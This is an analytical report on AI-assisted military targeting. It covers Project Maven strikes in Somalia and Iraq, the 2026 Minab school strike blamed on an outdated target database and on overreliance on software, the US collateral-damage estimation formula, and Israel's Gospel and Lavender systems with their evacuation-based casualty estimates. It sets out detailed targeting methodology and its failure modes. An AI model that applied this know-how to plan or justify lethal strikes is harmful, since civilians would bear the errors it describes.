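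The larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed in the same years. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened those requirements. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths from each one. The Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse.

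Information about which strikes used Maven is classified, but very few may have used it in the first months. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They returned to it only after a contractor came to work alongside them and adjust how they used it. Some of the "after" strikes therefore probably had no help from AI.

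Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and claims only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, not that it caused the increase. That is a fair reading of the counts, but they don't rule out a reduction. If looser rules would otherwise have pushed the death rate even higher, Maven could have prevented some deaths and the totals wouldn't show it.

Repeating the analysis with today's software would be harder. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), the United States carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia from January through November 2026, but Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

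### The February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven, an AI system, had helped to identify the targets. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

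Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military first judged in late 2024 that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. In July 2025, the Pentagon confirmed the death of one man. An Air Force general sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence, but his brother says the United States did not compensate them.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If the command can't tell which strikes used AI, finding no sign of it in this one is weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says those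 assessments have not examined the technology behind the choice of target.

The United States has therefore confirmed the death but not that AI played a role in it. Even if Maven found the car, al-Rawi may have died because nobody noticed a bystander next to a correctly identified target. Better image recognition could in principle have prevented that.

### Whether AI could save civilians

People also make deadly targeting mistakes without AI. In July 2016, American forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar in Syria and reported 85 fighters killed. Khan, investigating for the New York Times, found that they had hit houses where villagers were sheltering and killed more than 120 people. In early 2017, an American aircraft struck a vehicle in West Mosul that the military believed was a car bomb. It was carrying a couple and their two children, who were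 fleeing the fighting. They died along with three other civilians.

Supporters of Maven argue that software can notice people whom a tired or busy analyst overlooks. The best evidence is an incident in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm also found a person hiding in bushes whom none of the screeners had seen. Both examples show an advantage in noticing people, but two successes can't establish how often the software does better.

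In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed 10 civilians. One member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have been alive if AI had been put on drone camera feeds sooner, and blamed Google's resistance to the project. This is plausible only for some kinds of mistake. Image recognition could have helped if the drone's operators had overlooked people near the target, but it could have done little to correct a false belief that the target was a militant. In West Mosul, software could have correctly labelled the vehicle a car and the family would still have been in danger. At Tokhar, software couldn't have counted the people from camera footage because they were under a roof.

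When the Pentagon measured object identification in 2024, analysts identified 84% of objects and Maven identified 60%, so another Maven team member was wrong, for that task, to tell Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". A Google engineer who had opposed the company's involvement complained that people promise AI will save lives without specifying how. Kraus says it could do so by spotting civilians and warning signs that people miss, but regards the overall effect on civilian deaths as unclear. CSIS is more favourable and argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, partly because people can check its labels quickly. People can quickly confirm that an object is a truck, but finding out whose it is may take much longer.

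Greater accuracy might not reduce total civilian deaths if it also leads to more strikes. In Somalia, alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153. Civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total from rising. Deaths won't inevitably increase, because an army that can find targets faster may also be able to choose strikes with less risk to civilians. But the rules on when to strike could easily matter more than the quality of the detector.

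### The data that would settle it

Researchers would need a record of every strike that shows whether an AI detection first drew attention to the target, what other evidence supported the attack, which rules applied and how many civilians died. They could then compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, on similar targets and under the same rules. Manson told Hendrix that the military would also have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target. Because a few strikes can account for most of the deaths, the comparison would need hundreds of strikes, and probably several conflicts.

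A test on recorded video would be quicker. Analysts alone, software alone and analysts with software could each review footage from past operations, including strikes where investigators later established who had died. The military could then publish how many civilians each group missed and how many civilian objects it wrongly marked as military, with separate results for snow, jungle, cities and darkness. This would test claims like the one about the shepherd, but not whether faster detection leads commanders to order more attacks.

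Some of the necessary records may already exist. Maven's supporters told Manson that the system tags every piece of data, which would let investigators trace a decision. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has also created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If the strike's file kept those tags and notices, Central Command could find out whether AI had helped select the car beside al-Rawi.

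Investigating civilian deaths would still require staff, but in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about 90% of the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and reduced Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times.

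## Old records in a target database: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and the American military's target data still described it as a military site. No public evidence shows that AI put the school on the target list. The dispute is over whether the military relied on the Maven software for checks that the software didn't make.

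### From naval base to school

The base belongs to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which are separate from the regular military. Between 2013 and 2016, a new fence cut the building off from the rest of the base, according to a visual investigation by The New York Times (2026). Satellite images show that watchtowers near the building disappeared and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports, citing a Bloomberg investigation, that an image from 2018 already showed a football pitch, playground markings and rows for school assembly.

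The school kept some ties to the neighbouring base. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guards or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils had parents who worked on the base, while others were local children. These ties did not affect the pupils' civilian status.

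Nobody could tell from the air whether the men in the van at Barisha were fighters, but satellites could photograph signs of how the building at Minab was used, and at least one American analyst recognised them.

### A correction in the wrong system

The analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. The database still listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. A US official told the Associated Press that the discovery hadn't spread far enough between agencies and the staff who develop targets didn't know the building was a school.

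Reviewers examined the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Repeated reviews help only if the reviewers use different evidence. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing the school. At least one of them will notice it about 97% of the time. But if all five rely on the same wrong entry, they will probably all miss it, and their approvals will make the file look more trustworthy.

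The military's images of the site were reportedly seven years old. Their age doesn't fully explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 should have shown the same pitch and playground that were visible in the 2018 image. The military may have used a poorer or older image than the reports suggest. Or nobody may have examined the image closely, or somebody may have done so and seen the naval facility that the database entry had led them to expect.

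### MIDB and MARS

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains. The agency gives each potential target a "basic encyclopedia" reference, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. If an analyst learns that a building has changed use, somebody has to enter the change in MIDB. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

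The military's problem with old target data predates Minab. In the mid-2010s, some of its data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The DIA is developing an automated replacement for the database, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but it is years behind schedule. In 2020, congressional auditors at the Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

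The DIA's priorities made it more likely that this entry would go out of date. The New York Times reports that the agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy, which President Trump made one of the main targets of the war. The military therefore needed records that the DIA had had less reason to maintain. Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

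There were also fewer specialists to do this work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

MARS might have prevented the strike if it had connected the analyst's tool to the target database or compared the entry with newer images. A faster database without that connection would have kept the error.

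### Why ranking software inherits a record's errors

Software ranks possible targets by comparing information about each one, such as the type of site, its importance to the campaign and the weapons that could reach it. The ranking doesn't establish whether that information is true. If the database lists a school as a naval facility and the campaign gives priority to Iran's navy, well-designed software will rank the school high. Improving the ranking formula wouldn't help, because the error is in the database entry.

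Suppose that 1% of the entries in a database describe buildings that have since become civilian, and that these errors are unrelated to a target's priority. A command that attacks the 100 highest-ranked targets should expect to hit one such building. If software lets it attack 1,000 in the same time, it should expect to hit ten. Unless the checks also improve, faster planning increases the number of mistakes even if the error rate stays the same.

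Software can detect an outdated entry only if it has something to compare the entry with. It could check when somebody last verified the information, compare old and new images, or search public maps for a school at the same location. Some targeting experts want software to compare entries automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. The analyst's 2019 note would have been ideal for this purpose, but people and programs that used only the official database could not see it.

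### The checks before the attack

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the military would normally have handled a site like this one. The compound had probably been on a list of planned targets that US Central Command had compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and staff would have removed the school if anyone had identified it. Reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice an anomaly, they can request an analysis by image recognition software that compares satellite pictures for changes. Whether anyone requested one for Minab is unknown.

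Most of these checks happen only if someone has a doubt. Reviewers request the comparison when something looks odd. Target vetting is optional, and a commander has little reason to ask for it when a building is listed simply as a naval facility. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but the public doesn't know whether it started the vetting process.

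In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

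It isn't clear how many targets carried such a warning. A handful would have been easy to act on, but if most files had one, commanders would have had to delay much of the opening attack or choose which files to recheck first. Either way, somebody could have started with buildings beside a public road, where a change to civilian use was more likely.

The no-strike list, which should contain every known school, offered little protection. Wes Bryant joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024 and led its work on assessing civilian harm. He told the Associated Press that staff already knew the list was out of date, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts then stopped the office's work on updating it.

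Bloomberg reported that those cuts left fewer than 20 people working on civilian harm across the department, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the attack. If such a review takes ten minutes per target, Central Command's original team of ten could get through 1,000 targets in about 17 hours each, while the one person left would need 167 hours, or almost seven days of nonstop work. The larger team might still have missed the school, since it would have started from the same false entry. But its job was to look for civilians, so it was more likely than most to check what else was at the site.

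The cuts can't have caused the original error, because the entry had been out of date for years when Hegseth took office, and the analyst's note had been in the wrong system since 2019.

### The morning of the strike

The attack came on a school day. When teachers heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., they telephoned parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He left with his son for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. When he returned to the school, he found two burned bodies he believed were his relatives.

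The accounts differ on the sequence. Just Security puts the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. and describes three strikes on the compound. It reports that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first strike, before calling their parents, and that the second strike hit that room. Bloomberg, in its investigation, counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles that struck the school and its grounds. The Associated Press couldn't establish how many weapons hit the school itself.

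The missile almost certainly hit the building its planners had selected. The New York Times found that a precision strike damaged the school at about the same time as the attacks on the base. Amnesty International (2026) counted 12 other structures that the attack hit in the Guards' compound next door. People who had heard the investigation's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the DIA's data labelled the school building as a military target, and that Central Command used outdated data from the agency to create the coordinates. These findings suggest that the fault was in the target file, rather than in a weapon that missed the base.

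President Trump first blamed Iran, but the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, and a verified video shows one hitting the base beside the school. In March, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the military's initial investigation pointed to an American strike. According to Airwars (2026), the US government had still not formally admitted causing the deaths by June, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guards' base.

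### The number of dead

Airwars has the best-documented count. It spent months naming victims and reconstructing families, and identified 157 people killed, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 staff members and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168.

Other figures come mostly from Iranian officials and state media, and they conflict. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that on 3 March the judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead pupils but broke them down into 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120. American reports vary too. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* gives at least 165 dead, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. The highest total is in Cohen's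 *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report that cites Iranian state media.

| Source | Reported dead | Basis or breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 identified by name, including 123 children |
| WBHM | at least 165 | many of them children |
| Amnesty International | 168 | Iranian authorities' total |
| The New York Times | at least 175 | Iranian officials, who said most were children |
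| Bloomberg Government | about 180 | no breakdown |
| Cohen | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults, from Iranian state media |

The figure of 182 is probably a mistake, since 168 is the usual Iranian figure for all the dead, including adults. Some uncertainty was unavoidable because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable, Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and most foreign journalists couldn't enter the country. The number 168 has also become a political symbol, so the government has little reason to revise it. Iran's footballers wore it on their jackets when they arrived at the World Cup, and its negotiators called their team "Minab 168".

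### Human error or too much trust in AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. They thought new technology was an unlikely cause and attributed the strike to a kind of human error common in wartime. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who collect intelligence and analyse satellite photographs for target lists.

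Outdated records can lead a military to strike the wrong building even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff had too much work.

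Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error at Minab. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for software that searches public sources and reports when they conflict with a target record. But it hardly applies to the software the military had, since Maven was in use on the day of the attack and the school was still a target.

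Bloomberg's September investigation cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review, who described outdated intelligence, the cuts to civilian-protection staff and an overreliance on AI under time pressure. An order in the last days of February for an extensive assault had left much less time to finalise targets than in past wars. Using Maven, staff assembled and vetted proposed target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag the stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not. A summary of the investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), also lists excessive trust in AI among the causes.

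The officials named AI as one of several causes, and the Pentagon declined to comment while the investigation remained open. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI therefore goes too far.

The March and September accounts are mostly compatible. The officials who spoke in March explained how the false entry arose, and AI had no known part in that. The September account concerns why nobody caught it. People can be responsible for a bad record and also rely too much on software to catch it. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* similarly attributes the strike to outdated data that entered a fast, software-supported process with too little human review.

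On the second question, the September account deserves more weight. In March, investigators had only preliminary findings, and officials stressed that they didn't know why nobody had double-checked the data. By September the review was nearly complete. Still, the evidence comes from what officials told reporters, and officials may prefer an explanation that puts some of the blame on software.

The September account, in which Maven failed to flag the problem, is harder to reconcile with CNN's, in which software warned that the intelligence was old and commanders bypassed the warning. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program, or if they gave only the age of the data and staff expected Maven to detect that the building had become a school. If the warnings appeared in Maven itself, at least one account is incomplete, and the commanders' decision matters more than any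 software failure.

Palantir denies that it is responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. If that accurately describes what Maven could do in February, staff were relying on a check that didn't exist, which would be a failure of training and command as much as of technology. They would have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the software had checked the entry and found nothing wrong. In the more usual form of automation bias, a person accepts a machine's recommendation too readily.

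Some former officials have argued that the software largely worked as programmed and that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that these systems are mainly meant to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of the files in advance, so 86 seconds isn't how long they spent on each one. But a program built to increase the number of targets can work as intended and still leave people less time to verify them.

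### What is known about Maven's part

Maven's general role in the campaign is well established. According to Klare, senior American officials said it identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons. In their reported findings, investigators consistently trace the mistake at Minab to an old description of the site, which existed before the war and could have been produced without AI.

The evidence that AI contributed to this particular strike is weaker. It comes mainly from the officials who spoke to Bloomberg about time pressure and misplaced trust. Their account is plausible and specific, but no public document confirms it. Reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that the military used with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it doesn't directly create targets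 but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither report links Claude to the decision to attack the school.

Nobody has shown whether Maven recommended the compound, moved it up a list that people had already made, or only displayed it. These possibilities imply different degrees of responsibility. If planners had chosen the base years earlier and Maven only helped them assign a missile to it, the strike might well have happened without the software. If Maven raised the base's priority and the attack went ahead without anyone rechecking the site, the software contributed much more. It is also unknown how long the last reviewer spent on the file and whether the screen showed the age of the intelligence.

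The military's standard damage assessment could have answered some of this. Its first two stages took less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but Cohen reports that nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official said that the separate investigation replaced it, while other sources said that both could have been done at the same time.

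That investigation reached Central Command in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Hegseth's advisers told staff to keep it closed until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon has apparently not published it since.

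## Estimating how many civilians a strike will kill

At Minab, the military misidentified the building. Planners who identify a building correctly still have to forecast how many civilians an attack on it will kill. The forecast can determine which bomb they use, when they attack and who has to approve the strike. Planners know a good deal about the bomb from weapons tests, but usually much less about who will be inside the building.

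### The American calculation

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains the American method in detail. Its successor is classified, according to Defense Daily, so some of the rules may have changed.

An analyst starts with the weapon's collateral effects radius, which combines how far the warhead does harm with how far the weapon may miss. In the first three of five levels of analysis, the radius ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If nothing civilian lies within that distance of the target, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the analyst looks for a way to shrink the danger area, such as having the bomb explode underground or inside the target so that it throws fewer fragments. At the fourth level, the analyst also considers how well each type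 of neighbouring building resists blast, because falling walls cause most injuries indoors.

If civilian buildings are still within the radius, the analyst estimates casualties at the fifth level:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table with rows for places such as homes, schools and hospitals. Each row has one figure for the day, one for the night and one for special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor has only two values. For people indoors, it is 1 if any part of their building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches the building.

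Suppose a four-storey block of flats beside the target has 20,000 square feet of floor space, and half of that space is within the radius. If the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one during the day, the estimate for that half is 40 people at night and 10 during the day. The analyst compares both estimates with the cutoff in the rules of engagement, assumed here to be 15.

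| Part of the radius that reaches the flats | Night estimate | Day estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer half only | 10 | 3 | Attack at any hour |
| Inner half | 40 | 10 | Daytime attack only |

Moving the aim point a few metres could therefore cut the night estimate by three-quarters and remove the time restriction, even though the risk to the residents would change much more gradually.

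If the estimate is above the cutoff at every hour, the strike needs approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they have delegated it. The sample target card lists 250 expected casualties by day and 12 by night, so any cutoff from 12 to 249 would lead to its instruction to attack only at night. The cutoff determines who decides, but a commander whose estimate falls below it must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed numerical cutoffs from its doctrine in 2018.

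### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders never to treat the estimate as a precise casualty count. It doesn't account for weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions, or pedestrians and passing cars that planners can't predict. Leaving out secondary explosions could be a serious omission when the target is an ammunition store under a block of flats. When time is short, aircrew or a soldier on the ground can make a simpler estimate, often just by radio, and the Joint Chiefs accept that this carries more risk.

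According to a footnote in the instruction, most incidents of collateral damage happen because forces misidentify the target. The formula can't correct for that because analysts apply it to the civilian buildings around a target, and to the target itself only if they know that it also has a civilian use or that civilians are being held there. If a database lists a school as a naval facility, the estimate leaves out the school's pupils.

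Old information causes similar problems. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), required commands to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The images of Minab were reportedly seven years old.

Analysts can do all of this on a paper worksheet. With software, they can estimate casualties for thousands of buildings without anyone looking closely at each one. Israel's war in Gaza created a need for estimates on that scale.

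### The Gospel's building recommendations

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reports that the Gospel, the Israeli army's system for recommending buildings to target, can generate targets almost automatically and much faster than before. The article relies on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Human Rights Watch found less public information about how the Gospel works than about Lavender, but thinks it probably learns from known examples, as Lavender does.

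The sources divided the targets in Gaza into four groups: military sites (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" (including high-rises, universities and banks). Sources who had worked on strikes on power targets said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. By the military's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets. The air force's chief of staff said all the attacks had a legitimate military target. The number of these targets that the Gospel had recommended is not public.

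The number of people inside a power target matters a great deal. According to the intelligence sources, army rules before the war allowed attacks on these buildings only when they were empty. Testimony and videos from Gaza suggest that the army later hit some without warning the occupants.

The Israeli army had files on most potential targets, including homes, that listed how many civilians an attack would probably kill. "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home," one source said. That claim is hard to reconcile with +972 Magazine's later investigation of Lavender, which reported that automated software miscounted the non-combatants in each household. Both accounts could be accurate if the files were right when the war began but became outdated as most of Gaza's population moved in the following weeks.

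### Estimating who has left

On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. Officers showed journalists a map that divided the territory into 620 blocks, each coloured to show how many of its residents had left. The army was tracking more than a million mobile phones, mainly by working out which phone masts they could reach. Officers said the map helped the army decide what it could do in an area and which weapons to use.

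The reported method of estimating casualties is to take the number of people who lived in a building before the war and reduce it by the share of the area's residents who appear to have left. Nukta, relaying a December 2024 New York Times investigation, refers to a "crude statistical model" for assessing the risk to civilians.

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found that the source code of the military's evacuation website contained information on all 620 blocks, including population movements and the number of attacks. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch believes the military used such data to project civilian harm, but couldn't confirm this.

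If a building has 40 registered residents and the army judges the area to be 80% evacuated, the estimate is 40 × 0.2 = 8 people. But if some residents have stayed and taken in displaced relatives, 30 people may be there. A bomb that destroys the building could then kill almost four times as many people as the estimate.

The phone data could undercount the people still in an area. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, people struggled to charge their phones, and the fighting had damaged the network. If the software counts a phone that drops off the network as a departure, a family with a dead battery will seem to have left. Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions for 2.3 million people, so one dead phone could remove a parent and several children from the count.

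Even a perfect evacuation figure for a block, which had about 3,700 residents on average, is a poor guide to how many people are in one building. Suppose ten buildings had 40 residents each and exactly 80% of these people have left, so that 80 remain. If they have gathered in three of the buildings for company or safety, each of those holds about 27 people and the other seven are empty. The method estimates 8 people in each of the ten, which gives the correct total but is too low for three buildings and too high for seven.

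Better phone tracking wouldn't fix estimates of civilian deaths unless it could place people in particular buildings. An analyst might learn more by calling a neighbour, or by watching for a few hours to see who carries water inside.

### Alerts that a marked person is home

The errors in these estimates may not cancel out across many strikes, because the army didn't choose homes at random. It reportedly received "Where's Daddy?" alerts, usually when a person marked as a target arrived at their family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that sends such alerts, but not how it works.

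In the example with ten buildings, an alert is much more likely to come from one of the three occupied buildings than from one of the seven empty ones. The estimate for that building should rise as soon as the alert arrives, because a man who has come home probably has family there. If the software keeps using the average for the area, its estimates will tend to be furthest below the truth for the homes the army attacks.

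Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the army preferred to attack suspected militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. Their wives and children were also likely to be home during these attacks.

The estimate becomes less accurate if the army waits to strike after an alert. B., the senior officer who described Lavender's changing threshold, said the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses that officers had marked. By then a target might have left. Another source in the investigation, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), recalled many strikes on houses where the intended target turned out to be absent. +972 attributes such strikes to officers who didn't check in real time whether the target was home.

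Suppose the alert comes at 11 p.m., the strike follows six hours later, and the man has a 5% chance of leaving in each hour. The probability that he is still there at 5 a.m. is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If eight civilians remain in the house throughout, a series of such strikes would kill about 11 civilians for each militant killed, although the estimate in every file was eight. Relatives may also arrive during those hours and add to the deaths.

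In the American rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call collateral damage estimates "perishable". If a commander replaces the table's figure with a better one from observation, the new figure remains valid only while forces keep the target identified and their information on daily movements current. Under that rule, a count from 11 p.m. would have lapsed by 5 a.m. unless somebody had kept watching.

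### Limits on civilian deaths per strike

Two investigations found that the Israeli military greatly raised the number of civilians it was willing to put at risk. Two sources told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender had marked. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to GMA News' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. The Broome Advertiser, reporting on the same investigation, adds that the military removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger each day.

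| Target | Reported limit or approval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ranking militant, before the war | No civilian deaths | +972 Magazine |
| Junior militant marked by Lavender | Up to 15 or 20 | +972 Magazine |
| Wide range of military targets, including low-ranking militants at home | Up to 20 | GMA News |
| Battalion or brigade commander | More than 100, on several occasions | +972 Magazine |
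| Strikes approved by the high command | As many as 100, on a few occasions | Broome Advertiser |

The military acknowledged to The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement. According to JTA, the military also said that it had consistently used means and methods that "adhere to the rules of law", and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. In an earlier statement on Lavender, the military said that every strike requires a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. Neither response shows how accurate those assessments were.

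The occupancy estimate can matter as much as the limit. With a limit of 20, an officer couldn't approve a strike on a building with 40 registered residents if everyone were still there. If the software estimates that half the area's residents have left, the figure for the building falls to 20 and the officer can approve the strike. If it estimates that 80% have left, a building with 100 registered residents also qualifies. An army that overestimates evacuation can therefore permit far more dangerous strikes without changing the limit.

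+972 Magazine's sources said the army preferred unguided bombs for strikes on junior militants because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. The unguided bombs could bring down a whole building, putting everyone inside at risk. Fortune (2024) connects the use of cheap bombs to the low value the army placed on these militants as targets.

A daily limit on civilian deaths would have restrained the total. If each strike may endanger up to 20 civilians, the rules for single strikes permit up to 1,000 deaths on a day with 50 strikes. Actual deaths could be much lower, because many strikes would endanger far fewer than 20 civilians.

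Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths. The strikes could reflect high limits on civilian deaths or estimates that were too low. JTA describes a strike on a senior Islamic Jihad commander that came without warning and killed 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. To know whether officers accepted those deaths in advance or underestimated them, investigators would need the estimate the officers saw before they approved the strike.

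### Why a single number is not enough

Suppose a building beside a target contains a hall where 80 people gather one evening in ten. The hall is empty on the other nine, and planners don't know which evening people will be there. If a strike would kill everyone in the hall, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 0 = 8. A strike certain to kill eight people in a house has the same expected number. With a limit of 20 expected deaths, an officer could approve both strikes, although the first has a 10% chance of killing 80 people, four times the limit.

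The two cases also call for different precautions, but a commander who sees only "8" cannot tell them apart. Watching the hall for an hour could show whether it is empty, and waiting for another evening could prevent every civilian death. At the house, more watching would only confirm that eight people are inside, so saving them would require using a smaller weapon, striking somewhere else or calling off the strike.

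The American worksheet partly deals with this through its column for special events, which would show 80 if planners knew about the gathering. Reporting a range, or the chance of exceeding the limit, would give the commander more useful information, but only if the analysts were honest about how little they knew. An evacuation figure based on patchy phone data could easily support a range from zero to 40 for one building, which is a good reason to look again before attacking.

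A strike may kill no civilians even if the estimate behind it was poor. New Lines Magazine reconstructed an Israeli strike on a Beirut apartment that killed one man while his wife and child survived. An expert it consulted called their survival "pure luck" and thought the planners had accepted whatever civilian casualties might result. In the example of the hall, an army that carried out ten such strikes would still have a 35% chance of killing no one there. Its officers might then conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the estimate of 8 had been too high.

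### Deaths missing from the record

An army can correct its method of estimating civilian deaths by comparing many estimates with the deaths that followed. According to Defense Daily, if the American method overestimates casualties in some cases, improving it would give commanders more freedom to act, and if it systematically underestimates casualties, recalibration could fix the error.

Recalibration works only if investigators count deaths accurately. If analysts estimate 8 civilian deaths for each of ten strikes, they expect 80 in total. The strikes might kill 300, but investigators confirm only 50 because the other bodies are under rubble or nobody interviews the neighbours. An analyst who trusts the record will conclude that the method overestimates deaths and lower the next estimate from 8 to 5, when it should rise to 30.

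Labelling dead civilians as militants, as the battalion in Rafah reportedly did, has the same effect, as does ending a damage assessment once a drone has filmed the collapsed building.

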